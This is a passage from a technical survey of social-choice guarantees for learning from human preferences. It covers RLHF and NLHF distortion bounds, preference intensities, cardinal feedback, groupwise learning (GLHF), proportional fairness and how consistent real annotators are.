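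The formula requires everyone to have the same b, which amounts to the same β. A cautious person with a larger b takes longer and makes fewer errors, and the formula would treat some of that extra time as a sign of indifference. Response times also include reading time. Someone may need a minute to read two long answers and a second to choose between them, so differences in reading speed could hide differences in decision time. Echenique and colleagues discuss corrections for both problems, but the main theorem covers neither.

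A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The goal was to estimate the average weights people put on money and delay, without knowing who made each choice. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate was about 3.6 degrees from the target direction, compared with about 6.5 degrees for a Bradley–Terry fit that ignored response times. This supports the theory, but the gain is modest, and choosing between two payments takes much less reading than judging two answers from a language model. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, which would cost almost nothing to collect.

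### Marking strong preferences

A developer could ask people to mark which of their preferences are strong. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies rankings marked this way, with people and responses placed in a common space. A person strongly prefers one response to the next in their ranking if its distance from them is at most α times the next one's, where α is between 0 and 1.

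The marks can resolve the earlier example, where A is at 0 and B is at 2. Rankings couldn't show whether A's supporters were at 0 and B's at 1, or A's were at 1 and B's at 2. With marks, only A's supporters report a strong preference in the first case and only B's do in the second, so a rule can pick the better response in both.

Marks help less when there are many responses. For any rule that picks a single winner among m responses, the distortion is at least

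1 + 2 · max(α, (1 − α^k)/(1 + α^k)), where k is m/2 rounded down.

For α = ½, this is 2 with two responses, 2.88 with ten and almost exactly 3 with 50. Even at the most favourable threshold, it is 2.78 with 50 responses. A long chain of mild preferences can hide a large difference between the first and last responses, because nobody marks any of the individual steps.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues give a rule whose distortion is well below 3 when everyone has a strong preference near the top of their ranking. They think this is common, because people often divide options into a few good ones and many bad ones. But the guarantee requires people to mark every strong preference. If marking is voluntary, the lowest possible distortion is still 3, since people might mark nothing. Even then, if a rule ignores the marks people do make, its distortion can be at least 2.8 times as high as necessary with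 ten responses and α = ½.

### How many numbers does a developer need?

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the developer has everyone's full ranking and may also ask for a few utilities. Under its simplest rule, the developer asks each person for the utilities of their top λ responses and picks the response with the highest total, counting unknown utilities as zero. In the vote that A won by 51 to 49, asking each person only about their favourite gives A 51 × 0.6 = 30.6 and B 49 × 0.9 = 44.1, so the developer picks B, the better response.

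The rule's distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ. The best response can't have a higher reported total than the winner. Anyone who wasn't asked about the best response ranks λ responses above it, so it is worth no more to them than the average of the λ utilities they reported. These unreported utilities therefore add up to at most 1/λ of the total reported for the other m − 1 responses. None of those responses has a higher reported total than the winner, so the unreported utilities are at most (m − 1)/λ times the winner's reported total.

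A better rule uses the ranking to choose its questions:

1. Ask each person for the utility v of their favourite.
2. Set k thresholds at v divided by m^(1/(k+1)), by m^(2/(k+1)), and so on.
3. For each threshold, find the last response in the person's ranking that is worth at least that much. Because the ranking is already sorted, the developer can ask about the middle response, discard half of the list and repeat.
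4. Round each utility down to the nearest threshold, or to zero if it is below them all, and pick the response with the highest total.

Rounding loses at most a factor of m^(1/(k+1)), and the utilities below the last threshold can add the same amount again, so the distortion is at most 2m^(1/(k+1)). This takes on the order of k log m questions. The table gives these bounds for 10,000 responses.

| Rule | Questions about utility per person | Distortion at most |
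|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | 1 | 10,000 |
| One threshold | about 15 | 200 |
| Three thresholds | about 43 | 20 |
| Thirteen thresholds | about 183 | 3.9 |

These rules pick a single response and need no limit on utilities. With only one threshold, they match the 2√m guarantee of the stable lottery rule. Nobody can rank 10,000 answers, but people can be asked about a small sample. With nine sampled answers, asking for the utilities of the top three guarantees a distortion of at most 3.7 relative to the best of the nine.

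### Can people give useful numbers?

AI developers have mostly avoided numerical feedback because they expect it to be noisy, inconsistent between people and tiring to give. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tested these worries by asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They want numbers because training makes trade-offs between prompts. A comparison counts removing a dangerous medical error and correcting a spelling mistake as one win each, and people may choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases.

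Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, forming a dataset called CardinalPrefs. They stated amounts out of a fixed budget but paid nothing. Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO so that the difference in fitted reward matches the stated amount. They ran three experiments:

- In the first, two hypothetical models differed on three prompts. The new method chose the model that the labeler preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO.
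- In the second, an existing reward model supplied exact numbers in place of people. The new method achieved 50% more average reward than DPO.
- In the third, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labelers' amounts. It favoured the preferred response about as often as DPO did (52% against 51%). Weighted by willingness to pay, the figures were 57% and 53%. It did worse on differences of style, with 56% against 67%.

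The first experiment is the best evidence that real, noisy numbers contain useful information. We can learn little about people from the second, because its numbers had no noise. In the third, the gains came where the labelers said gains mattered.

Noise is the easiest objection to answer. Random errors in stated amounts cancel when a developer averages them, whereas averaging choices leaves the bias from the logistic curve. Amanatidis and colleagues show that their bounds still hold with a worse constant when answers are inaccurate. If every answer is within a factor of 2 of the truth, the distortion grows by at most a factor of 4. The extra time also looks modest, since labelers in the willingness-to-pay study reported that each judgment took 6% to 10% longer. People who find numbers difficult can instead answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether one response is at least twice as good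 as another. Amanatidis and colleagues show that these questions can also keep distortion below a constant. On the unit-sum scale, this takes on the order of (log m)² questions per person.

Differences in how people use the scale are harder to deal with. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation and point out that rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change that person's preferences. This is enough for their purpose of serving a single preference, the developer's, but not for average welfare, where the scale determines each person's weight. Dividing by the standard deviation assumes that everyone cares equally overall, while using the raw amounts gives more weight to people with more money. Numbers therefore show the relative strength of one person's preferences, but comparing strength between people still requires an assumption.

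Exaggeration is a problem whenever people care about the result. If people can report any number, one person who reports a utility of a million can decide the outcome. A fixed budget limits this, because claiming more for one improvement leaves less for the others, but someone who cares about only one topic can still put the whole budget on it. Users who know that their feedback will shape a product have more reason to do this than paid labelers, who have little.

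## Can every group of users be given the guarantee?

D(β) limits the loss in average welfare, but the average can be high while many people get nothing. Suppose 51% of people value response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. At β = 5, A wins 51% of comparisons, so RLHF and NLHF both give A every time unless a KL limit prevents it. Average welfare is then 0.51, the highest any lottery can achieve, so neither method loses anything by the measure used so far, even though 49% of people get no value.

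Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a near-tie of this kind in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* and add that the outcome is unstable, because both methods would switch from always giving A to always giving B if 2% of people changed sides. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility a "minimal requirement".

*Group distortion* is the same ratio computed within one group. It divides the average welfare the group's members would get from the lottery that is best for them by the average welfare they actually get. In the example, this ratio is 1 for the 51% and infinite for the 49%. Tossing a coin between A and B makes it 2 for both groups, and no single lottery can keep both below 2. If ten groups each want a different answer and value the others at 0, any single lottery leaves some group with a distortion of at least 10.

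### Giving different groups different answers

A language model can use different lotteries for different users. Brodkey and colleagues point out that assistants with user accounts often have access to users' custom instructions, settings and saved memories. Suppose two equally large groups want opposite answers. Every fixed lottery then has an average welfare of 1/2, while a policy that knows each user's group and gives the preferred answer has an average welfare of 1. Its distortion over the whole population is 1/2, below the usual minimum of 1, because the benchmark is still the best single lottery.

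If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF on each one. But a user may be a nurse, a parent and over 45, and the best lotteries for those three groups may differ. Training a separate lottery for every combination of groups would avoid the conflict, but 20 groups can form about a million combinations, and most of them would have hardly any data.

Brodkey and colleagues propose *groupwise learning from human feedback* (GLHF), which trains one policy for all the groups. The developer names the groups in advance and needs to know which ones each user belongs to, during and after training. Each person makes only one comparison. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single lottery for that group within the KL limit, and the bound on it approaches D(β) as the data grow.

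### How GLHF works

The algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. At the start, every lottery equals the reference policy and all weights are equal. Training then repeats these steps for one person at a time:

1. Mix the lotteries of the person's groups, giving more influence to groups with larger weights and learning rates. The mixture is the current policy for this person.
2. Ask the person to compare two responses.
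3. Give the winner a positive score, in proportion to the current policy's probability of the loser. Give the loser a negative score, in proportion to the probability of the winner.
4. In each of the person's groups, raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's. If the new lottery breaks the KL limit, replace it with the closest one that doesn't.
5. Raise the weight of each of these groups if its old lottery had a positive average score, and lower it if the score was negative.

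The learning rates fall as a group accumulates data. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds, so a developer can answer a new user by picking a round at random and using that round's policy for the user's groups.

For example, suppose a user is a nurse over 45, and the two groups have equal weights and learning rates. The nurses' lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the over-45s' lottery gives them 40%, 50% and 10%. The current policy for this user averages the two lotteries, giving 60%, 30% and 10%. If she prefers B to A, B can score 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and A can score −0.3/0.9 = −0.33. The average score is then −0.2 for the nurses' lottery, +0.2 for the over-45s' lottery and zero for the mixture. With learning rates of 0.5, the nurses' weight falls by 10% and the over-45s' weight rises by 10%. B's probability rises from 10% to 15% in the nurses' lottery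 and from 50% to 61% in the over-45s' lottery.

The mixture's score is always zero, so the changes in weight cancel out in every round. Only the learning-rate adjustments can raise the total weight, and they do so very slowly. If one group's lottery kept beating the policy among that group's members, its weight would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible. So no group's lottery can beat the policy by much. Step 4 also ensures that no fixed lottery within the KL limit beats the group's own lottery by much.

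Together, these facts mean that within any group, no fixed lottery wins much more than half of its comparisons against the policy. NLHF has the same property for the whole population, and the proof of its guarantee also works within a group. Brodkey and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a better worst-case factor, because group membership may be unrelated to what people want.

An earlier method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, minimises the training loss of the group where it is highest. Brodkey and colleagues explain that this may do little for the other groups, which can have lower losses and still be far from the best they could get. GLHF instead compares each group with its own best lottery.

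Even if the guarantee holds for every group, it may not hold for the whole population. Suppose there are three equally common types of user, and everyone values A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains types 1 and 2, and another contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives A only to type 2 has a distortion of 2 in both groups, because half of each group gets A. But only a third of all users get A, so the distortion for the population is 3. Developers can avoid this by adding the whole population as a group.

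### How much data the groups need

Let W_k be the average welfare of group k under GLHF, and W_k* the most that a single lottery within the KL limit could give it. With high probability, every group has

W_k ≥ W_k*/D(β) − 2ε_k/β.

Here ε_k bounds the average margin by which any fixed lottery could beat the policy in group k. It shrinks roughly in proportion to

√(R · (τ + log K) / (T · p_k)),

where T is the number of comparisons, p_k the group's share of the population, K the number of groups and τ the KL limit. R depends on how developers choose the pairs.

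If every pair is chosen equally often, R is the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2. Choosing pairs actively, by drawing one response from the current policy for that person and the other at random from the rest, lowers R to m − 1. With m = 1,000 responses, R falls from 499,500 to 999. Active choice avoids pairs in which the policy almost never gives either response, since comparing them gives little information about how good the policy is.

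Suppose there are six responses, six groups that each contain at least 10% of people, and a KL limit of 0.5. To guarantee an ε_k of at most 0.1 in every group with 95% confidence, the exact bound requires about 3.3 million comparisons with active choice and 9.8 million with random pairs. At β = 5, an error of that size lowers welfare by at most 0.04. Having 600 overlapping groups instead of six would less than double the number of comparisons, as long as each group still contains at least 10% of people. Halving the smallest group's share doubles the number required.

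### When a group's members nearly agree

D(β) allows for any amount of disagreement inside a group. Brodkey and colleagues prove a better bound for groups whose members want similar things. Let s_k be the group's *shortfall*, the difference between the average welfare its members would have if each got their own favourite response and the W_k* that the best single lottery gives them. Apart from the error due to limited data,

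W_k ≥ W_k* − (D(β) − 1) · s_k.

Suppose β = 5, the best single lottery gives a group 0.80, and individual favourites would give it 0.85. The shortfall is 0.05, so GLHF gives the group at least 0.80 − 1.53 × 0.05 = 0.72, and the group's distortion is at most 1.11. The general bound guarantees only 0.32. The new bound is better whenever the shortfall is less than W_k*/D(β).

The proof applies the linearisation lemma to how far each response falls short of a person's favourite, rather than to the utilities. If one lottery gives nearly everyone their favourite, its shortfalls are close to zero, and the curvature of the logistic function has little effect. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows the model to give every time, the distortion approaches 1. But a strict KL limit can create a large shortfall even when everyone agrees. For example, if the only response of any value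 is so rare in the reference policy that the model can give it just 7% of the time, the shortfall is 93% of that response's value.

This result suggests that developers should define groups by what their members want, not just by demographic labels. If a group splits 51 to 49 over two opposite answers, its minority can get nothing, just as a minority of the whole population can. Treating that minority as a separate group would protect it, but only if the developer can identify its members.

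### Two small experiments

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings, which let them measure welfare directly. One study used the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. The researchers set aside 375 people to help choose the groups, which left 3,369 respondents. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

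A program turned the ratings into one comparison per person. The coffee with the higher rating always won, and a coin toss settled ties. The policies started by giving each coffee an equal chance, with a KL limit of 0.5. The researchers trained on nine-tenths of the respondents and measured welfare on the rest, using 100 different splits with 50 runs each.

The other study used ratings from a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of human preferences. The model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", four correct and two wrong, while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. The study combined separate ratings from the same persona into 1,497 artificial respondents. The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group in each run, averaged over all runs.

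| Method | Coffee ratings | LLM-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, a random coffee served the worst-off group better than NLHF did. NLHF raised overall average welfare by favouring popular coffees, but it lowered welfare in several groups. A looser KL limit made this worse, because it let NLHF move further towards the popular coffees. GLHF's worst-group distortion fell when the limit was loosened. GLHF beat NLHF in all six groups, with the largest gains for older people, women and people with less expertise, but it was only slightly better than a random coffee.

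GLHF still had lower worst-group distortion than NLHF when the simulated choices contained errors. At β = 4, the distortion was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF on coffee, and 1.06 and 1.32 on the LLM-generated ratings. Choosing pairs actively helped only a little, since four or six options leave few uninformative pairs to avoid. It lowered GLHF's distortion from 1.09 to 1.08 on coffee and from 1.10 to 1.07 in the other study.

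These results are encouraging but narrow. Nobody trained a language model, and a program made every comparison. The researchers also chose several groups whose tastes differed from the population's for that reason, which leaves more room for a group-aware method to improve on the alternatives. They assumed that a given rating means the same for everyone and that the lowest rating is worth zero, and the ratios depend on that zero point. They did not compare the method with others that use group information.

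The experiments also do not test the theoretical guarantee. When choices contain no errors, D(β) is infinite. Even with errors, the coffee study had only about 430 training comparisons from people aged 45 or over, for whom the bound on ε_k is about 2.6. Because a margin can never exceed 1, the theory guaranteed nothing for this group, and GLHF did much better than the guarantee required.

### One lottery for everyone, judged by fairness

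GLHF is no help if the developer can't tell which groups users belong to. Another approach keeps a single lottery and changes how to measure the loss. Ebadian and colleagues, who designed the stable lottery rule for average welfare, also studied *proportional fairness*, a measure from research on communication networks. For a lottery π, it is

PF(π) = maxₓ [ the average over people of u(x)/u(π) ],

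where u(x) is a person's utility for response x and u(π) is their expected utility under the lottery. It is the largest average factor by which people's utilities would change if everyone got some particular response instead. The best possible value is 1.

In the 51 to 49 population, always giving A has an infinite value, because the 49% get nothing and would gain from B. A lottery that gives A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time has a value of 1. Switching from the lottery to always giving A would multiply the utility of the 51% by 1/0.51 and reduce everyone else's to zero, so the average factor is 0.51/0.51 = 1. Switching to always giving B also gives an average factor of 1.

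This measure needs no common scale. Doubling all of one person's utilities doubles both u(x) and u(π), so their ratio stays the same.

The *distortion for proportional fairness* is the worst value of PF(π) over all utilities that fit people's rankings. Ebadian and colleagues prove that some lottery always keeps this distortion to at most 2(1 + ln 2m), and that no rule can guarantee less than ½ log₂ m. The table compares these bounds with those for average welfare on the unit-sum scale. Each cell gives the range that contains the best possible guarantee.

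| Responses | Distortion for average welfare | Distortion for proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 20 | 3.3 to 12.6 |
| 10,000 | 50 to 200 | 6.6 to 21.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 10.0 to 31.0 |

Average welfare has the larger bound because rankings don't show who cares most, which doesn't matter for proportional fairness. Rankings still hide how far down someone's list the good responses go, but this causes a loss of only order log m. The proof of the upper bound has four steps:

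1. Take one person and one response x, and let h be the total probability that the lottery gives to x and to everything the person ranks above it. All of these are worth at least u(x), so u(π) is at least h · u(x), and the ratio u(x)/u(π) is at most 1/h.
2. Think of an opponent who picks x to make the average of 1/h as large as possible. By the minimax theorem, we can let the opponent announce the probabilities of each x before we choose the lottery. We then use those probabilities half the time and pick uniformly the other half.
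3. Go down one person's ranking and add up the lottery's probabilities. The running total starts at 1/(2m) or more and ends at 1. The opponent's probability for each response is at most twice the lottery's, so the expected value of 1/h is at most twice the sum of each response's probability divided by the running total.
4. The first response contributes 1 to that sum. Each later one contributes no more than the rise in the logarithm of the running total, and these rises add up to at most ln 2m.

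For the groups of 40, 35 and 25 whose majority preferences form a cycle, the fairest lottery chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 37%, 35% and 29%. Its distortion for proportional fairness is 1.82, compared with 1.98 for the random dictator and 2.57 for the maximal lottery. Always choosing the same response has infinite distortion, because some people rank another response above it and may get no value from the chosen one.

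A low PF(π) protects every group, even those nobody has named, but the protection can be weak. If a group makes up a share s of the population, switching to any other response could multiply its members' utilities by at most PF(π)/s on average. With 100 responses and a group of 10%, that limit is a factor of 126. A random dictator does better if the group has a shared favourite, since it picks that favourite at least 10% of the time. But it doesn't account for shared second choices. If 1,000 people have different favourites, get nothing from each other's, and all like X just as much as their own, everyone would be 1,000 times better off with X.

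The same bound applies to Nash welfare if we measure it by the geometric mean of people's utilities. The guarantee is much weaker if we judge a lottery by the utility of the worst-off person. Ebadian and colleagues note that the best distortion is then of order m on the unit-sum scale, which a uniform random choice already achieves.

These results assume complete, error-free rankings. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine how unequally utilities are spread, even when utilities are based on known features. Kim and colleagues therefore pursue a more modest goal, using only error-free win rates. They want each response's probability to be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. A random dictator would match these shares exactly, but the shares can't always be calculated from win rates.

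Win rates do limit the shares. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each of the others, so the share of people who rank it first can't exceed its lowest win rate. In the population of 40, 35 and 25, the lowest win rates are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. These add up to 100%, as the shares must, so they are the exact shares. In other populations, many different sets of shares fit the data, and Kim and colleagues' method chooses a lottery based on the range of possibilities.

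A proportional lottery produces less welfare than a policy that can tailor its answer to each user's group. If 90% of people want only A and 10% want only B, the lottery gives every user A with 90% probability. Average welfare is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.90 for always giving A and 1 for giving each user what they want. On average, the lottery gives A to 90% of the people who want B, and B to 10% of the people who want A.

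## How close does ordinary feedback come to the worst case?

The lower bounds come from populations that researchers designed to make rules fail. Feedback from real annotators rules out many of those populations, so the possible loss on a given dataset may be much smaller. For pairwise comparisons, β is the first thing to estimate, because the guarantees for RLHF and NLHF depend on it.

### How consistent are real choices?

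β is easiest to interpret as an error rate. If a person comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 picks the worse one with probability e, then

β = ln((1 − e)/e) and D(β) = β/(2(1 − 2e)).

D(β) is 1.37 at a 10% error rate, 2.34 at the 1% rate that Gölz and colleagues consider, and 3.46 at 0.1%. Once errors are rare, each tenfold drop in the error rate adds only about 1.15 to D(β), so a rough estimate of it is good enough.

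People seldom compare their best option with their worst, though, so the evidence has to come from ordinary pairs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analysed four sets of human choices. In one, people decided which of two patients should get a kidney, and 23% of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen. People changed their answer on 6.9% of these repeats, which the researchers treat as the share of answers that no model of the person could predict.

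Another dataset, Community Alignment, contains choices between language-model responses. The analysis used data from 2,387 annotators, who made 57 comparisons each on average. Models fitted to each person's choices predicted up to 77.3% of that person's other choices. No model can predict people's choices better than their consistency allows, so the annotators' average error rate is at most 22.7%.

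Each error rate implies a minimum for β, which depends on how far apart the two options in a pair are on average.

| Average difference in utility | Kidney choices: β at least | D(β) at least | LLM responses: β at least | D(β) at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 13 | 12.3 | 6.1 |

These are minimums because the differences vary from pair to pair. If some pairs are nearly tied, they account for most of the errors, and people are more consistent on the rest than they are on average.

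Which row applies depends on what 0 and 1 stand for. If 0 is the worst answer a person might plausibly see, two candidate answers may well differ by 0.25. If 0 is gibberish, two competent answers may differ by only 0.1, which puts D(β) above 6. So even a precise estimate of consistency leaves the guarantee uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### What win rates can rule out

In the population that Gölz and colleagues used for their lower bound, every comparison was a tie. A clear win rules out such a large loss. Suppose x and y have the same average welfare. At β = 5, x wins most often, in 63.3% of comparisons, when 26% of people prefer y by a full point and the other 74% prefer x by 0.35. This is the maximum because the straight line through those two points on the logistic curve is never below the curve. Any response that wins more than 63.3% of comparisons must therefore have the higher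 average welfare.

The same line shows how much better y can be if x only ties with it.

| β | Win rate above which the winner must be better | Largest possible gap in average welfare behind a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 52.7% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 63.3% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 73.9% | 0.32 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to individuals in the Community Alignment dataset, and these preferences split about 80 to 20 on an average pair. If everyone picks their preferred answer 77.3% of the time, an 80–20 split produces a win rate of about 66%. That is enough to determine which response is better at β = 5 but not at β = 10. Many pairs are closer than average, and for those the win rate is not enough at either value.

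### The safest lottery for one set of rankings

Boutilier and colleagues gave the first linear program to find the lottery with the smallest worst-case ratio for one set of error-free rankings, with utilities on the unit-sum scale. The difficulty was that expected welfare multiplies probabilities by utilities, and both are unknown.

*Computational Aspects of Distortion* has a simpler solution. It proves that in some worst case, everyone divides their point equally among their top few responses and gives nothing to the rest. The program works as follows:

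1. A lottery p has a ratio of at most d if no response x and no utilities make W(x) − d·W(p) positive.
2. Each person contributes to that difference separately. Any utilities that fit a person's ranking are a mixture of equal splits over their top 1, top 2 and so on, so one of these m splits makes the contribution largest.
3. If the split covers the top r responses, the contribution is 1/r times (1 − d·P) when x is among them, and 1/r times (−d·P) when it isn't. P is the lottery's total probability for the top r.
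4. Because d and p appear only as a product, the program can treat q = d·p as a single unknown. The entries of q add up to d, so the program minimises their total. Dividing q by that total gives the lottery.

For the groups of 40, 35 and 25 whose majority preferences form a cycle, the best lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 39%, 34% and 27%. Its worst ratio is 1.81. In one worst case, the 40 value all three options equally, the 35 each split their point equally between B and C, and the 25 each give their whole point to C. C is then worth 0.558 on average and the lottery 0.308. The random dictator's worst ratio on these rankings is 1.86, only slightly higher than the best lottery's, while Borda's is 5.5.

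A developer may prefer to keep a familiar rule and check how risky it is on the data at hand. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* also gives an algorithm for this check. It uses no linear program and runs in time of order nm log(nm) for n people and m responses.

### Using known features

Ge and colleagues, who proved that the best lottery has a distortion of order √d when utilities are weighted sums of d features, also optimise the lottery for the observed data. In their model, average welfare depends only on people's average weights. Each comparison limits what one person's weights can be, and together these limits define the possible averages. Their program finds the best lottery against a few of these averages, then adds the possible average that is worst for that lottery. It repeats these steps until it can't find a worse average. Because the program uses only pairwise comparisons,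 it can also handle partial rankings.

The √d guarantee requires a rule that knows the features. Ge and colleagues show that a rule without them can still guarantee order d by drawing from a stable lottery over committees of 2d responses. The harmonic rule, which is nearly optimal on the unit-sum scale, fails here because it is sensitive to duplicates. If everyone values one response at 1 and 9,999 copies of another at 0, everyone ranks the good response first, but the harmonic rule picks it only about 5% of the time.

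Ge and colleagues tested their methods on film ratings from MovieLens, using groups of 100 users and 25 films, and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. As expected, the optimised rules had the lowest worst-case ratios. The ratios fell as the number of features grew, even though the theoretical lower bound rises. When the researchers measured welfare with the fitted utilities instead of the worst possible ones, even plurality did well.

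This may be partly due to the scaling. Each person's weights and each response's features sum to 1, so spreading both over more features moves all utilities towards 1/d and every ratio towards 1.

### Average losses and measured losses

Averaging over random populations doesn't give a single answer either. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) draws every utility independently from the same distribution, then divides the expected welfare of the best response by that of the winner. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, this ratio is at most 2, even for a rule that ignores the votes. With 1,000 people and 100 responses, the ratio for such a rule is about 1.05, because averaging over so many independent utilities leaves every response with an average close to 0.5.

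Caragiannis and Fehrs also prove that the ratio can be of order m for every voting rule if people very rarely value a response at 1 and otherwise value it at 0. In their proof, high values are so rare that the expected number in the whole population is one. The person with that value ranks the response first, but everyone else's ranking is random, so the votes contain little information about which response it is. The ratio is large, but the welfare at stake is one person's satisfaction among thousands of people. Neither distribution resembles real annotators, whose tastes are correlated.

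Actual ratings are more informative. Boutilier and colleagues used ratings of the eight most-rated jokes in a large dataset to compare voting rules on 406 groups of 100 people. Borda's average distortion was below 1.009, and its worst was about 1.1. However, the researchers added 10 to each rating, which originally ranged from −10 to 10, and this affects the result. If the best joke averages 3 and the winning joke 2.9 on the original scale, the ratio is 1.034. Adding 10 raises the averages to 13 and 12.9, which reduces the ratio to 1.008.

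Wojtowicz and colleagues used a stricter baseline. They compared the welfare a rule gains over tossing a coin between two options with the largest possible gain. The table shows the share of the possible gain that a random dictator loses. The last column gives the average gap between the shares of people who favour each option.

| Choices | Loss | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
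| Language-model responses (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 41 points |

In theory, a random dictator can lose almost the entire gain. The baseline in the table is a coin toss. If it were always choosing the option with lower average welfare, every loss in the table would be half as large.

These figures are also some evidence that the worst case is atypical. If the size of the majority were unrelated to the difference in average welfare between the options, the random dictator would lose at least 34% on kidneys, 40% on language-model responses, 48% on food and 59% on trolley problems. The actual losses are smaller in all four datasets, so large majorities tended to coincide with large differences in average welfare, whereas the worst case requires a large difference when the vote is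 nearly tied.

A weakness of the evidence is that Wojtowicz and colleagues inferred the utilities from the choices themselves, so someone who answers carefully looks the same as someone who cares a great deal.

The losses are relevant to RLHF because it can act as a random dictator. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this happens if labels contain no errors, each person labels the same share of every question, training questions match those in deployment, and the model gives each answer as often as its reward model predicts people would choose it. RLHF that always gives the highest-scoring answer behaves differently, and the table does not cover it.

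### Does a ratio exaggerate small losses?

In the lower-bound population at β = 5, the best response is worth only 0.015 more than the others on a scale from 0 to 1, which does not seem alarming. Ge and colleagues suggest *regret*, the absolute difference in welfare, as another objective for future work.

Regret has a different worst case. Suppose 42% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while 58% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.35. At β = 5, every comparison is again a coin flip, but a is now worth 0.42 on average and the others 0.20. With many responses, no rule that uses one comparison per person can avoid a loss of about 0.21 in cases like this. NLHF's loss never exceeds this at β = 5, because its policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the best policy. NLHF is therefore optimal by both measures.

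Regret never exceeds 1, so it cannot grow exponentially as RLHF's distortion does, but the same weakness can still make RLHF choose a much worse response. In the earlier case, the KL limit leaves RLHF a choice between a and b, while nearly all the comparisons involve a third response, c. Suppose β is 10, 94.4% of people value c at 1, a at 0.65 and b at 0, and the other 5.6% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Then b gets the higher reward, so the model chooses b, whose average value is 0.06, over a, whose average value is 0.61.

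A second objection is that adding a constant to everyone's utilities changes the ratio but not the choices, as happened in the lower-bound population. This doesn't undermine the upper bounds. If we subtract the value of each person's least favourite response from all of that person's utilities, the choices stay exactly the same and the utilities stay between 0 and 1, so the guarantees for RLHF and NLHF still apply. They therefore hold even when welfare is measured as the gain over each person's worst option, which is the most demanding choice of zero point.

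This makes the guarantee stronger when all the candidates are decent. If everyone values every response at 0.5 or more, utilities differ by at most 0.5. At β = 5, the distortion factor is then D(2.5), or 1.47, and it applies only to welfare above 0.5. If the best response is worth 0.9, NLHF guarantees at least 0.5 + 0.4/1.47 = 0.77, compared with 0.36 under the usual bound. The unit-sum results don't apply after the subtraction, because people's utilities no longer add up to the same total.

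### Who decides how much each person counts?

Choosing any common scale is a moral decision as well as a technical one. If two people both use the full range from 0 to 1, a mild irritation for one can count as much as a serious harm for the other. Boutilier and colleagues concede that standard utility theory offers little basis for comparing utilities between people, but they reply that work on auctions and online markets routinely assumes such comparisons are possible. They also argue that the assumption is approximately right in many of the settings they consider, such as recommendations for groups.

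Gölz and colleagues use a weaker condition that lets people who care little have low utilities for everything, but a common β then determines how one person's utilities compare with another's.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. If society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then its preferences must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem supports adding utilities but does not determine the weights.

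The guarantees still hold, but are weaker, if the correct weights differ from person to person by a factor of at most k. The ratio of the best policy's welfare to the selected policy's welfare then rises by at most a factor of k, so NLHF's distortion is at most k·D(β), or 7.6 at β = 5 and k = 3. If the weights can differ by any amount, there is no guarantee. Proportional fairness avoids this problem because it needs no common scale.

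### If people don't choose as the model assumes

A common β is the least realistic of the assumptions about choice, since annotators differ in care and expertise. NLHF's proof still works if everyone's β lies between a minimum and a maximum, but the bound becomes

(β_max/4) / (σ(β_min) − ½).

If β ranges from 4 to 6, the bound is 3.1, compared with 2.5 when everyone has a β of 5. If β ranges from 2 to 10, the bound is 6.6. It becomes infinite if some people may answer completely at random, because their preferences then don't affect the data. However, random clicking that is unrelated to what people want does no harm, because it shrinks every margin by the same proportion and so doesn't change the policy that NLHF selects.

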